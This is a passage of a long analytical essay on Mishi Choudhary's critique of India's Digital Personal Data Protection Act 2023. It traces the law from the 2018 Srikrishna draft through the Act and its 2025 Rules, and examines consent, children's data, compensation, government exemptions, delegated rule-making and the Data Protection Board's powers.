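# Mishi Choudhary on India's data protection law, from the 2018 draft to the 2023 Act

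## How the law was made and where Choudhary stands in the debate

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 is India's first general law on what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. It covers 1.4 billion people, and commentators often compare it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Parliament passed it in August 2023, six years after the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Most of it takes effect only in May 2027.

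Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, criticised the law through several of its drafts. In 2010 she founded SFLC.in, a digital rights legal organisation in Delhi, and ran it as president and executive director until 2017, according to Asia Society's *Mishi Choudhary (Class of 2015)*. She was one of the lead counsel in the case that ended Section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which allowed prison terms for "offensive" online messages. She also took part in the Indian campaign for network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

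For much of that time she also worked at the similarly named Software Freedom Law Center in New York, which gives legal help to free software projects. She started there in 2006, became legal director in 2015 and left in August 2022, according to the Center's *Mishi Choudhary Departs SFLC* (2022). Newspaper bylines sometimes confuse the two organisations. Choudhary stopped running SFLC.in in 2017, so its later statements on the bills are the organisation's own, and she may not agree with everything in them.

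She went from New York to Virtru, a data security company, as senior vice president and general counsel, and Virtru (2022) announced the appointment on 23 August. According to Virtru (2025), she was still there in September 2025, as senior vice president and lead counsel, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, gave her one of its annual awards. Virtru sells products that protect email and files, and demand for such products may grow when privacy law gets stricter, so she has a commercial interest in the subject as well as a professional one.

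### The privacy judgment and the law's two main parties

A retired judge, K. S. Puttaswamy, had challenged Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity scheme, in the Supreme Court. The government argued that the constitution contained no right to privacy. In August 2017 nine judges unanimously rejected that argument in a ruling now known as the Puttaswamy judgment.

The right they recognised has limits. Under the judgment's test, as Anandan (2026) summarises it in *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, an intrusion must rest on law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate. Suppose a city police force wants to keep the location records of every phone at a protest. It needs a law that authorises the collection; an internal order is not enough. It needs a legitimate aim, such as finding the people who set fire to a bus. The collection must also be proportionate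 to that aim, and a plan to hold everybody's records for ten years would probably fail this requirement.

Four of the nine judges also wanted legislation. In an opinion quoted in The Leap Blog's *A pragmatic approach to data protection* (2018), they told the government to "examine and put into place a robust regime for data protection" that balanced individual interests against the legitimate concerns of the state. Legislation mattered in practice because fundamental rights in India mainly bind the state, so a person with a grievance against a shopping app needs a statute.

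The 2023 Act defines two main roles. The data principal is the person whom the personal data is about. The data fiduciary is the company, public body or person that decides why and how to process it. When a woman orders medicine through a pharmacy's app, she is the data principal. The pharmacy is the data fiduciary because it chose to ask for her prescription and address and decided what to do with them. A courier firm that only delivers to the address on the pharmacy's instructions is a "data processor". European law calls the same two main roles "data subject" and "controller". The Indian drafters took "fiduciary" from the law of trusts, where it means someone who must act in another's interest.

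### From the first draft to the Rules

Before the 2023 Act, India had no standalone data protection law, as PRS Legislative Research points out, though the Information Technology Act of 2000 contained some provisions on personal data. Officials had produced privacy drafts in 2011 and 2014, according to Deccan Herald's *Personal data bill and dissent*, but neither became law.

The new attempt began in July 2017, a month before the Puttaswamy judgment, when the government set up a committee of experts under a retired Supreme Court judge, B. N. Srikrishna. A year later the committee submitted a Personal Data Protection Bill (the 2018 draft). It set out India's first full scheme of consent, individual rights and a strong regulator, and would have made companies keep a copy of personal data in India. The IT ministry asked for public comments that August. It reportedly received more than 600 and,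 Deccan Herald writes, refused to publish them.

In December 2019 the government introduced its own version in Parliament (the 2019 bill). It kept much of the committee's structure but let the central government exempt its agencies by order, whereas the committee had insisted on a law passed by Parliament. Srikrishna said the change would turn India into an "Orwellian State", as NDTV's *As India Reconsiders Data Privacy Rules, What's At Stake* and BloombergQuint's *India’s Data Protection Law* both report.

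The bill then went to a joint committee of the two houses, which took two years, changed its chair and had its deadline extended more than once. Its report of December 2021 proposed 81 amendments and made 12 recommendations. The largest change extended the bill to non-personal data, meaning data that identifies nobody, such as traffic counts. Millennium Post's *Flaccid, finite framework* observes that this turned a privacy bill into a bill about data in general. Srikrishna thought the joint committee's report, too, heavily favoured the government.

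The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, citing the number of changes the committee wanted and the need for a comprehensive legal framework.

A much shorter replacement (the 2022 draft) came three months later. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, it dropped the special categories for sensitive and critical data, the duty to store data in India, penalties based on worldwide turnover and the whole subject of non-personal data. It replaced the earlier bills' regulator with a Data Protection Board of India (the Board) to enforce the law. It also left much more for the central government to decide later. The 2019 bill had listed caste, tribe and religious or political belief as sensitive data, as Anandan notes, but the final law gives them no extra protection.

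Parliament passed the Act in about a week in August 2023. The Act replaced the 2022 draft's loose idea of "deemed consent" with a closed list of "legitimate uses" that require no consent. Unlike the draft, it also allowed transfers of data to any country the government does not restrict, and it excluded personal data that people have themselves made public. The government notified the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025 (the Rules) more than two years later, in November 2025. The Rules supply the working details, such as what a consent notice must contain and how a company reports a breach.

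### What is in force in December 2026

The government chose to start the law in three stages.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the legal basis of the Board, the government's power to make rules, and an amendment to the Right to Information Act |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | Notice and consent, the rights of data principals, the duties of data fiduciaries, the exemptions, and the Board's main powers to inquire and to fine |

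A consent manager is a company through which people can give, review and withdraw consent to many apps from one place. It is accountable to the data principal (the person the data is about), whereas cookie banners on European websites serve the sites that install them. Applicants must be Indian companies with a net worth of at least 2 crore (20 million) rupees. They can now apply through an online portal, but the provisions that let people use a consent manager do not take effect until May 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*).

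The applications go to the Board, which had no members. Rijo reports that the government had announced no appointments as of 12 November 2026, a year after the Board was legally established. Raghvendra Kumar Chaudhary (2026) reports in *India's Data Protection Board* that courts had meanwhile begun to refer litigants to it.

In 2026 the government issued a Removal of Difficulties Order, which lets it settle practical problems in an Act without going back to Parliament. The order clarifies consent for children and people with disabilities, and the duty to carry out data audits, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). In February 2026 the transparency activist Venkatesh Nayak asked the Supreme Court to strike down several sections of the Act and two of the Rules. Anandan says the question in the case is whether such broad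 exemptions are compatible with the Puttaswamy judgment.

None of this moved the main date. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), a wire report on the ministry's statement of 14 November, still gives 13 May 2027 as the start date for rights, duties and penalties. If the pharmacy in the earlier example sold its customer's prescriptions today, she could not yet use any right under the Act and would have to rely on the law of 2000. Even if the Board had members, it could not yet fine the pharmacy. The amendment to the Right to Information Act, however, has applied since the first day, eighteen months before the data protections take effect. It narrows what citizens can learn from the state by removing the public-interest test under which officials could release personal information.

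### Choudhary's complaint about the process

Choudhary objected to how India was making this law as well as to what was in it. She did so most directly in an op-ed for the Financial Express, an Indian business newspaper, which was summarised by IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. She wrote that there had been "serious discussion" of the Personal Data Protection Bill but not much action. The country needed "a law that makes it simple for us to understand our rights" but was getting "burdensome bureaucracy" and "a cacophony of legislators going through the motions for years".

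The summary is undated, but the op-ed most likely dates from between 2020 and the withdrawal of the 2019 bill. The summary describes Choudhary as legal director of the Software Freedom Law Center, a post she left in August 2022, and the line about legislators fits the bill's long committee stage much better than the months after the 2018 draft.

Choudhary returned to the theme after the bill was withdrawn, in *India's data protection bill goes back to the drawing board*, written with Prasanth Sugathan, the legal director of SFLC.in. The time to pass the law, they wrote, "was the day before yesterday", because food rations, taxes and health care already ran on digital systems, while India lagged years behind other countries in protecting the data they held.

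The record supports her complaint about delay, since nearly ten years will separate the Srikrishna committee's appointment from the day a data principal can first enforce a right. Her charge of needless bureaucracy is harder to judge because it combines two complaints, that the bill was hard for ordinary people to follow and that it burdened everyone with procedure. In a press comment on one of the bills, which SFLC.in reposted as *Experts pick holes in data protection Bill*, she made only the first complaint, saying the text made it "cumbersome" for data principals to understand and use their rights.

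The 2022 draft was short and dropped many of the heavier duties, but Choudhary still didn't like it. She told Deccan Herald, in *Glaring gaps, missing pieces in draft data protection bill*, that the protection of children's data was the "only good thing" in it. Evidently a simpler text was not enough for her if it gave people less protection.

Choudhary argues that the law's form of consent gives people too little control over their data, a position she had already taken in a co-written 2018 essay. She thinks the law leaves the government too much power over personal data and too much influence over the Board meant to enforce it. She has also criticised the burden on companies, which is somewhat at odds with her demand for stronger rights, since companies would have to do work to uphold those rights.

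Her opponents start from India's capacity to regulate. Carnegie India's *Withdrawal of Proposed Data Protection Law Is Pragmatic Move* (2022) points out that the GDPR consolidated existing rules. European courts had decades of case law, and many member states already had data protection authorities. India had minimal regulation, almost no case law and few people who could run a regulator. The paper argues that the 2019 bill copied the European scope with "none of the prerequisites", and that the new authority would have struggled to interpret its own powers.

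In *Resisting the Leviathan* (2022), Anirudh Burman applied the argument to the 2022 draft. He called the draft "pragmatic, evolved, and contextual" and thought it balanced privacy and the economic use of data better. He preferred a Board with a narrow role to the powerful regulator of the earlier bills. The government makes a similar case for the Act, which it describes with the acronym SARAL, Hindi for "simple".

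This is a serious argument, and Choudhary agrees with it on one point, since she too found the 2019 bill overloaded. But it depends on a modest law being easier for India to put into practice than an ambitious one. Three years after Parliament passed the modest 2023 Act, the government had still not named any of the Board's four members.

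## Why Choudhary argues for control instead of consent

Six months before the Srikrishna committee submitted its draft, while it was still consulting the public, Choudhary and Eben Moglen published *Protecting people rather than data with Data Protection* (2018), an essay on what the law should do. Moglen is a Columbia law professor who chairs the Software Freedom Law Center in New York. They objected even to the term "data protection": "We are trying to protect people, not data."

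Suppose a travel site keeps its customer database safe from thieves, but uses it to charge a woman more because her messages show that her father is ill and she must fly tonight. The site has done its job if the law's purpose is to keep data safe, but it has to answer for the price if the purpose is to keep people safe. Choudhary and Moglen hold that everyone is entitled to control the collection of information about their body, behaviour and thoughts, citing the Puttaswamy judgment.

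They then argue that consent cannot give people this control, because information about one person is usually information about others too. Their example is a user who lets a platform read all her mail in return for a free email account, which also gives the platform what her friends and family wrote to her. She may think the risk worth taking for herself, but her children might not.

A person asked for consent is also badly placed to judge her own risk, since she cannot know how her life, or technology, will change. They write that today's easy consent "might very well be tomorrow's disastrous mistake". A message about a blood test may seem harmless when she is 25 but matter a great deal when she applies for insurance at 45.

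They conclude that the law should aim at control, and that "socially-determined general standards of care" should replace consent. A standard of care legally requires everyone in a line of business to take a certain level of caution, whatever the customer has signed. Restaurants, for example, must meet hygiene standards and don't ask diners to sign a form accepting the state of the kitchen.

Control and standards of care solve different problems, though Choudhary and Moglen do not separate them. Control helps people who could not foresee the consequences of sharing their data, because a person who can see who has her data and cut them off can correct an old mistake. It does little for her correspondents, because she can still open her mailbox to the platform, including her brother's letters. Only a rule that binds the platform regardless of her choice will protect him. The standard of care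 is therefore the stronger half of their proposal, but they say almost nothing about who would set it or what it would contain.

### The committee's answer, and the case for consent

The Srikrishna committee also saw that consent was weak, and its remedy was surprisingly close to the essay's. Although it called consent "the bulwark" of data processing, as HuffPost reports, it added a duty that consent could not remove. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, people depend on a service provider to get the service, so the provider must deal fairly with their data and use it only for authorised purposes. This is why the law calls companies "fiduciaries".

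The committee also borrowed from product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. BloombergQuint reports that under the committee's "modified consent framework", a company would be liable for harm to the data principal even if she had agreed to the processing. NewsClick's *Srikrishna Committee Report* compares a bad privacy policy to a faulty car. Someone who buys a car with bad brakes can recover her losses even if she never inspected the brakes, and someone who clicked "I agree" without reading the policy would be able to do the same.

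In the 2018 draft this became a duty to process data in a "fair and reasonable" manner, with a penalty of 4% of worldwide turnover for breach. The draft did not define the phrase, because the committee wanted courts and regulators to work out its meaning over time, which makes it very close to a socially determined standard of care. PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection (Draft) Bill, 2018* objected that a company would find it hard to prove it had met an undefined standard, and that two firms in the same trade might follow different standards. The same objection applies to Choudhary and Moglen's proposal.

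The 2019 bill kept the duty, but the final law, the Government of India's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), omits it. The Act still calls companies fiduciaries and gives them specific duties on accuracy, security and erasure. Beyond those, a company with consent may process data for any purpose "not expressly forbidden by law". The essay's criticism therefore applies more strongly to the Act than to the draft that followed the essay.

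People want different things, which is still a good reason to rely on consent. One woman will happily trade her shopping history for discounts, while her neighbour would refuse however large the discount. Consent lets each of them choose, whereas a general standard applies the same rule to both. SFLC.in made a version of this argument in its comments on the 2018 draft. It wanted people to have a right to opt in to every use of their data, and thought that by making these choices over a lifetime they learn what to disclose and what to keep secret.

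The usual objection to relying on consent is that nobody has time to read privacy policies. Law and Other Things' *The Consent Regime under DPDPA, 2023* cites an estimate by the researchers McDonald and Cranor that reading every policy one meets would take 244 hours a year, or about forty minutes a day. Even so, the article calls consent the most substantial safeguard that an average user has today. Consent can also be defended as respect for people's choices. That is a fair answer to the worry that people can't foresee the consequences of agreeing, since adults make risky decisions all the time. But it doesn't justify letting one person's consent override the choices of others it affects, such as her brother.

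### Logs, "copyleft" and safety by design

The essay proposes that every request for personal data be logged. The person concerned could read her log in real time with publicly available tools and see who wanted information about her, for what purpose and under what safeguards. An entry might show that an advertising firm asked for her location at 9.14 a.m. to choose an advertisement. Choudhary and Moglen's model for control was DigiLocker, the government's online document wallet, in which citizens decide who may see certain official papers.

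The Act contains a weaker version. Under section 11 a data principal can ask a company for a summary of her data and the identities of everyone it has shared the data with. She has to know which company to ask, and she learns about the sharing only after it has happened. The 2019 bill would have gone a little further by letting her see in one place which companies had received her data.

Universal logs would be hard to run. A busy phone could produce thousands of entries a day, and without good software to sort them, people would ignore the log as they ignore privacy notices. The log would itself be sensitive, so someone would have to store it securely and show it only to the right person. The email user's brother, who has no account with her platform, could read his entries only if the platform first identified him, which would mean collecting more data about him. Section 11 lets companies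 keep secret what data they share with authorised bodies investigating crimes, and a live log would need a similar exception, or suspects could follow an investigation as it happened.

The second proposal takes its name from free software, where both authors worked. A "copyleft" licence lets anyone modify a program, but anyone who distributes the modified version must pass on its source code under the same terms. Choudhary and Moglen wanted a comparable rule for personal data, requiring anyone who processes information about people to give those people the results. If an email provider concludes from a user's messages that she is pregnant or looking for a new job, it should share that conclusion with her.

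The 2018 draft came fairly close to this. Its right to data portability covered the data in any profile a company had built, and the company had to supply it in a format that other software could read. But a company could refuse if complying would reveal a trade secret or was not technically feasible. SFLC.in called this a loophole, since a company could choose not to build the feature and then claim it was infeasible. The Act dropped portability. The copyleft idea also has a limit, because much of what companies learn from data, such as a sales forecast, concerns millions of people at once and cannot be divided into individual users' shares.

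Third, Choudhary and Moglen wanted safety "designed in" to technology, not "bolted on" afterwards. A messaging service has safety designed in if it encrypts messages so that its own staff can't read them, but not if it stores them in readable form and forbids staff to look. Virtru, her later employer, sells products with safety designed in, but she signed this essay four years before she joined the company, so the job can't explain her view. The 2018 draft provided for privacy by design, while the Act uses the looser phrase "appropriate technical and organisational measures".

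### The email example under the Act

Suppose Meera opens a free email account after May 2027, when the Act's main provisions take effect. The provider scans messages to choose advertisements. Her brother Arjun, who uses a different service, writes to her about his diabetes.

Under section 4, the provider needs either Meera's consent or one of the legitimate uses listed in the Act. If it asks for consent, it must tell her under section 5 what data it wants and why, how to withdraw consent and raise a grievance, and how to complain to the Board. She can read this in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution. Section 5 does not require the provider to tell her who else will receive the data or how long the data will be kept.

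Section 6 of the Act requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and limits it to the data necessary for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks for a patient's phone contacts. Even if she agrees, her consent doesn't cover the contacts, because the app doesn't need them to provide medical care.

This may not protect Meera. Her provider doesn't need to scan a letter for advertising in order to deliver it, but it can name advertising as a separate purpose, for which scanning is arguably necessary. The 2019 bill would have stopped the provider from refusing her an account if she said no, because a company could not make a service conditional on consent to the use of data it did not need for that service. The Act has no such clause, so Meera would have to rely on the words "free" and "unconditional", and the Board or a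 court would have to decide what they mean.

If a user withdraws consent, the provider must stop scanning within a reasonable time and make its contractors stop. It must erase her data unless another law requires it to keep the data. Earlier scanning remains lawful. She bears the consequences of withdrawing, which may include losing the account.

Section 6 refers to a person's consent to the processing of "her personal data". Information about Arjun's diabetes is his personal data, so on a plain reading Meera cannot consent for him. The provider might rely on section 7(a), which covers data that someone has volunteered for a particular purpose without objecting to its use. That would probably cover delivering his letter, since he sent it for that purpose, but it's hard to see how it covers advertising. On paper, then, the law is consistent with Choudhary and Moglen's point and gives the provider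 no obvious right to mine what he wrote.

In practice, Arjun may never find out. A company must give notice under section 5 only when it asks for consent, and nobody is asking him. Only people who have given the company consent or volunteered their data under section 7(a) have the right to see, correct and erase it. If the provider says it never relied on either for Arjun, he cannot demand to know what it holds. The provider must still secure his data, tell him about a breach that affects him and answer his grievance, and he can complain to the Board if the answer does not satisfy him. He cannot complain about Meera, because the Act does not cover what individuals do for personal or domestic purposes.

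The 2018 draft would have treated him better, because it tried to address this problem and the Act does not. It required a company that got data from someone other than the person concerned to notify that person as soon as reasonably practicable and name the source. Applying this rule to every sender of every email would have been a nuisance, and perhaps unworkable.

Consent managers don't help him either, since he has no consent to manage. They could help Meera remember which of forty apps she had said yes to. Choudhary and Moglen had rejected the approach in advance, writing that the law they wanted was not about "getting, managing, or automating consent". That seems too harsh, because a single screen that shows every permission and can revoke any of them gives a person a fair part of the control they wanted, though only over data she knowingly handed over.

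### Her objections to the 2018 draft

When the committee's draft appeared, Choudhary's complaints were more practical. In a comment collected by SFLC.in, she said that withdrawing consent "is not simple and makes us responsible for all the legal consequences that follow". She acknowledged that it was "a tricky task to balance".

She was half right about the draft. A marked-up copy of the Government of India's *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* (2019) shows that both the 2018 draft and the 2019 bill required withdrawing consent to be about as easy as giving it. Her point about the consequences of withdrawal was sounder. In the 2018 draft, a person who withdrew consent for data needed to perform a contract bore "all legal consequences". Firstpost explains that the clause was meant to protect companies. For example, a customer who orders a kettle and then withdraws permission to use her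 address can't blame the shop when the kettle doesn't arrive. But the phrase was so broad that a customer might reasonably fear a lawsuit.

The 2019 bill dropped the link to contracts and made people bear the consequences whenever they withdrew consent "without any valid reason". The Act has neither limit and makes the data principal bear the consequences of any withdrawal, so its wording is wider than the clause Choudhary attacked. In the Act's milder illustration, a shopper who withdraws consent may lose the use of the shop's app, but the shop must still deliver what she has paid for. If the Board follows the illustration, most people have little to fear beyond losing a service.

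The 2018 text supports her other complaint, that the bill made rights "cumbersome" to understand and use. SFLC.in pointed out that the notice had to contain so much detail that few would read it, and that companies could charge people for using some of their rights. People needed an order from an adjudicating officer to stop a company disclosing old information. They could complain only if a violation had harmed them or was likely to, and they had no right to have their data deleted.

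The Act fixes much of this. Notices are shorter, people can demand erasure, and a complaint no longer requires harm. It does so partly by offering fewer rights, having dropped data portability. Complainants must first go through the company's own grievance process, and the Act adds a penalty of up to 10,000 rupees for a false or frivolous complaint.

### Children

Choudhary has been happiest with the law where it protects children. In 2018 the committee's plan to restrict tracking and targeted advertising for everyone under 18 worried technology companies. "Children are more vulnerable than adults, so longer the protection, the better," she said in a comment that SFLC.in reposted, adding that companies would obviously want a lower age. She also praised the children's provisions of the 2022 draft.

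The Act still treats everyone under 18 as a child. Section 9 requires a parent's verifiable consent before a company processes a child's data. It also forbids tracking children, monitoring their behaviour, aiming advertisements at them, or processing their data in ways likely to harm their well-being. The 2018 draft banned profiling and advertising only for companies that the regulator classed as "guardian" fiduciaries, such as sites aimed at children. The Act's ban covers every company unless the government exempts it. The government can also lower the age for a company whose processing it finds "verifiably safe".

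Under the Rules, a company must check that the person who consents as the parent is an identifiable adult. It can use identity details it already holds, details the parent supplies, or a token from a service such as DigiLocker. Schools and clinics, among others, have limited exemptions.

In 2018, SFLC.in argued against strict parental consent because it thought children would lie about their age and parents in India often know less about the digital world than their children do. It preferred to put the whole burden on companies by banning the harmful practices outright. The Act both requires parental consent and bans harmful practices, and the ban is much the better measure. Parental consent has the weaknesses of all consent, and a company may have to check the age of every user, including adults, to find out who is a child. The ban applies whether or not a parent consents, so it is the closest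 thing in the Act to the standard of care that Choudhary and Moglen wanted for everyone.

### Who gets the money

Choudhary and Moglen's last proposal in the essay was that large processors of personal data post performance bonds with a public regulator. In construction, a contractor puts up money or a bank's guarantee, and the client draws on it if the contractor abandons the job. The regulator would use the data processors' bonds to pay people who had "probably been harmed" by a company's breach of the law, without years of litigation.

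The BigBasket case shows why the word "probably" matters. In 2020 a security firm reported that the names, addresses and phone numbers of some 20 million customers of this grocery service might have leaked. According to Deccan Herald, there were then reports that someone was reselling the data as records from Flipkart, another shopping site, and a man complained that 996 of his Flipkart reward coins had been spent on a pizza voucher. He would struggle to prove in court which leak was to blame, but under the bond scheme a likely connection would be enough.

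The main difficulty, as the same case shows, is deciding how large the bond should be. A bond of 100 crore (1 billion) rupees, divided among 20 million customers, comes to 50 rupees each. A much larger bond would tie up money that a growing company needs. SFLC.in suggested insurance as an alternative, which would cost less up front and might reward careful firms with lower premiums. But it wanted all data fiduciaries to carry one or the other, which is hard to reconcile with its statement in the same document that the law should demand nothing a small business can't do as easily as a large one. The essay avoids this problem by proposing bonds only for large processors.

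Indian law has treated victims in quite different ways.

| Scheme | What must be shown | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Section 43A of the Information Technology Act | A company's negligence in securing sensitive data, and wrongful loss or gain | The victim |
| Choudhary and Moglen's bonds | Probable harm from a breach of the law | The victim, through the regulator |
| 2018 draft | Harm from any violation | The victim, on an adjudicating officer's order |
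| The Act | A significant breach of the Act or the Rules | The government |

The 2018 draft was the most generous of the official schemes on compensation, though it set no amounts. Business Standard reported that privacy advocates doubted many people would bother to claim, since the awards might be small. That is a fair argument for fines. If a company causes 20 million people a trivial loss each, none of them may find it worthwhile to claim, but under the Act the Board can fine the company up to 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees for poor security. However, India did not have to choose between fines and compensation, since the 2018 draft included both.

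Under section 34 of the Act, all of those penalties go to the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account. The Board can send a dispute to mediation, where a company might agree to pay, but the Act does not let the Board order compensation. Section 44 also repeals section 43A from 13 May 2027, when data principals gain their new rights. A victim might still try an ordinary suit for damages, but section 39 bars civil courts from any matter that the Board has power to decide, so her lawyer would have to argue that compensation is not such a matter.

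## Government exemptions, rule-making and the Data Protection Board

The Act binds government bodies as well as companies. Its definition of a "person" includes the state, so a ministry that holds tax records is a data fiduciary and must keep them safe. But the central government can exempt state bodies from the law, and between 2018 and 2023 most of the conditions on that power disappeared.

### How the exemption grew

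Suppose an intelligence agency wanted the location records of everyone who attended a protest in Delhi. Under clause 42 of the 2018 draft, it would have needed a law made by Parliament that authorised the collection and set out a procedure for it. The collection would also have had to be necessary for the security of the state and proportionate to that aim. According to PRS Legislative Research, the agency would still have had to process the records fairly and keep them secure.

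The Government of India replaced this with clause 35 of the 2019 bill, which would have let it exempt an agency from the whole law by its own order if it thought this "necessary or expedient". "Expedient" is a weak test, since a measure can be expedient merely because it saves officials trouble. The bill also added public order and friendly relations with other countries to the acceptable aims, so the agency could have cited the risk of a blocked road. But the government would still have had to record its reasons in writing, and the agency would have had to follow whatever procedure, safeguards and oversight the rules laid down. The joint committee wanted that procedure to be fair, reasonable and proportionate.

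Clause 18 of the 2022 draft dropped both the written reasons and the safeguards, so the government could exempt an agency just by publishing a notification in the official gazette. Section 17(2)(a) of the Act keeps this arrangement and also exempts the central government's use of data it receives from an exempt agency. If the agency sent its list of protesters to the home ministry, the ministry could keep the list without following the Act either.

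| Text | Who can lift the law | Test | Conditions on the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft, clause 42 | Parliament, by passing a law | Necessary for the security of the state, and proportionate | The procedure in that law, fair processing, data security |
| 2019 bill, clause 35 | The central government, by an order with written reasons | "Necessary or expedient" for security, public order or another listed aim | Procedure, safeguards and oversight set by rules |
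| 2022 draft, clause 18 | The central government, by notification | In the interests of a listed aim | None required |
| The Act, section 17(2)(a) | The central government, by notification | In the interests of a listed aim | None required |

The Act requires the government to hear a company and record its reasons before blocking the company's online service under Section 37, but it requires neither step before the government exempts an intelligence agency. Blocking under Section 37 also requires the Board's advice and at least two earlier fines by the Board against the company.

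It is also unclear how much of an agency's work the exemption covers. Section 17(2)(a) exempts processing by an agency that the government notifies "in the interests of" security and the other aims. If that phrase describes the processing, the Act still applies to the agency's payroll data, but if it describes the government's reason for choosing the agency, all of the agency's processing is exempt.

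Other exemptions in section 17 apply without a notification. Anyone who processes data to prevent, detect or investigate an offence is exempt from most duties, but must still keep the data secure. The Act requires processing to be "necessary" for enforcing a legal claim or for a court's work, but the clause on offences omits the word. The 2022 draft had a similar exemption, and PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* pointed out that the National Crime Records Bureau, which keeps police data, would not have to report a breach. The Act also does not require state bodies to erase data they have finished with.

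Section 17(5) contains the widest power. For five years after the Act commences, the government may exempt any data fiduciary, public or private, from any provision of the Act for a period it specifies. The subsection doesn't mention security or any other purpose for these exemptions.

Choudhary's complaint about government power predates most of these changes. In a 2018 comment collected by SFLC.in, she listed "extensive powers to the States" among the things that stood out in the committee's draft, but she didn't say which powers she meant. If she meant the security exemption, she was being harsh, because that draft limited the exemption more strictly than the other three versions did. Her criticism would have been more justified if aimed at another clause, which let the state process data without consent for any service it provided. As PRS noted, this covered state-owned banks and phone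 companies, although in its report the committee had wanted to limit it to welfare and regulation.

When the final bill reached Parliament in August 2023, SFLC.in objected that it gave the government many powers without enough guidance on how to use them, according to ThePrint's *Modi govt tables long-awaited data protection bill in LS*. The statement came from the organisation, not from Choudhary herself.

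### The defence of the exemptions

Ministers have replied that the exemptions are few and constitutional. Their number hardly matters if one of them can cover anybody. The claim that they are constitutional has some basis, since the aims in section 17(2)(a) closely follow the list in Article 19(2) of the constitution, which sets out when the state may restrict free speech. But Article 19(2) allows only "reasonable restrictions", and the Act copies the aims without the word "reasonable".

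Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said in August 2023 that the bill would let the government lawfully access data for national security and in emergencies such as pandemics and earthquakes. An unnamed official had earlier told Deccan Herald that departments needed to study data to improve welfare schemes. These are good reasons to process data, but the Act provides for most of them elsewhere. Section 7 allows processing without consent in epidemics and disasters. Section 17(2)(b) covers research and statistics, provided nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person.

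The strongest argument for section 17(2)(a) is national security, because an agency cannot send a suspected spy a consent notice without alerting them. But the need for secrecy does not justify also exempting the agency from the duty to protect its files from theft.

Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, made a better argument in BQ Prime's *Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2022*. He said that a data protection law could not take away people's constitutional rights, and that the Supreme Court requires the government to act reasonably whether or not the bill uses the word. He thought critics should stop imagining bad intentions and "go to court" the first time the government does something wrong.

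Matthan is right about the law. Section 17 can exempt an agency from the Act but not from the Puttaswamy judgment, so the agency in the example would still need a legal basis and a proportionate reason for collecting the protesters' locations. But a protester cannot sue until she finds out about the collection, and the Act does not require an exempt agency to tell her anything.

Britain's data protection law also exempts national security, PRS notes, but a separate 2016 law governs intelligence agencies' bulk use of personal datasets. The agencies need a warrant from a minister, which a judicial commissioner must approve first, so the check doesn't depend on the target finding out about the surveillance. The Srikrishna committee also expected a separate law to cover matters such as how long agencies could keep data. India had no such law when PRS wrote about the 2022 draft.

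### Rules that Parliament need not vote on

Choudhary called the 2022 draft the "As May Be Prescribed By Govt Bill". In Indian statutes, "prescribed" means set out in rules, which the government writes after Parliament passes the law. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, found the phrase "as may be prescribed" 18 times in the draft, according to BQ Prime. Choudhary told Deccan Herald that all laws need rules, but this one left too many details to them, so it was "mostly a fig leaf" and the power rested with the government.

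Under section 40 of the Act, the government must publish a proposed rule before making it. It published the draft Rules in January 2025 and notified the final version that November. Section 41 requires it to lay each rule before both Houses of Parliament for a total of thirty days while they are sitting. The Houses can change or cancel the rule only if both agree before the end of the following session. The rule can operate in the meantime, and whatever officials have done under it stays valid even if Parliament cancels it.

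The government must win a vote in both Houses to pass a bill, but opponents of a rule must win in both to stop it. A government with a majority in either House can therefore keep any rule it likes.

The government does not even have to lay before Parliament a notification under section 17 that exempts an agency from the Act. Section 41 requires this only for rules and for notifications that restrict transfers of data to a foreign country or change the penalties.

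Choudhary distrusts rules because the government had used them in recent years "to extend its own jurisdiction", as she told Deccan Herald. She gave no example there, but the Information Technology Rules of 2021 would fit. They put online news publishers under a code of ethics with government oversight, although the Act they were made under was not about journalism. The Bombay High Court suspended part of them in August 2021.

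The final Act partly addresses her complaint. The 2022 draft left the Board's composition, the selection and removal of its members, and their terms of service to the rules. The Act itself sets the members' qualifications, length of term and grounds for disqualification. But section 40 still lists 25 matters for the rules to settle, and adds a catch-all for any others.

Matthan welcomed the short text. He argued that technology changes faster than legislators can follow, so a detailed law dates quickly, and that Parliament should state principles and let others apply them as things change. He recalled that people had found the 2018 draft too complex, and said they now complained that the new text was too simple. Manish Sehgal of the consultancy Deloitte expected practical guidance to fill the gaps, as it does in Europe, where the European Data Protection Board still publishes guidelines on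 the GDPR.

But that body consists of data protection authorities, which are independent of their governments. In India, a ministry writes the rules for a law that is also supposed to restrain ministries. A regulator could have provided the same flexibility, as proposed in the 2018 draft.

### What the Board can do

Choudhary has called the Board "toothless", but that will be wrong with respect to companies once the Board's main powers begin in May 2027. It will then be able to summon witnesses, demand documents, inspect data and issue binding directions. It will also be able to order urgent measures after a breach and impose large fines.

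The Board cannot start a case by itself. Under section 27 it needs a report of a breach, a complaint, a reference from the central or a state government, or a court's direction. If a taxi app secretly sold its passengers' trip histories, for example, the Board could not open a case unless a passenger found out and complained, or the matter reached it by one of the other routes.

| | Regulator in the 2018 draft | The Board |
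|---|---|---|
| Write regulations | Yes | No |
| Supervise companies without a complaint | Yes | No |
| Impose fines | Yes, including a share of worldwide turnover | Yes, up to fixed amounts and only for a significant breach |
| Award compensation | Yes | No |
| Detain people to enforce its orders | Yes | No |

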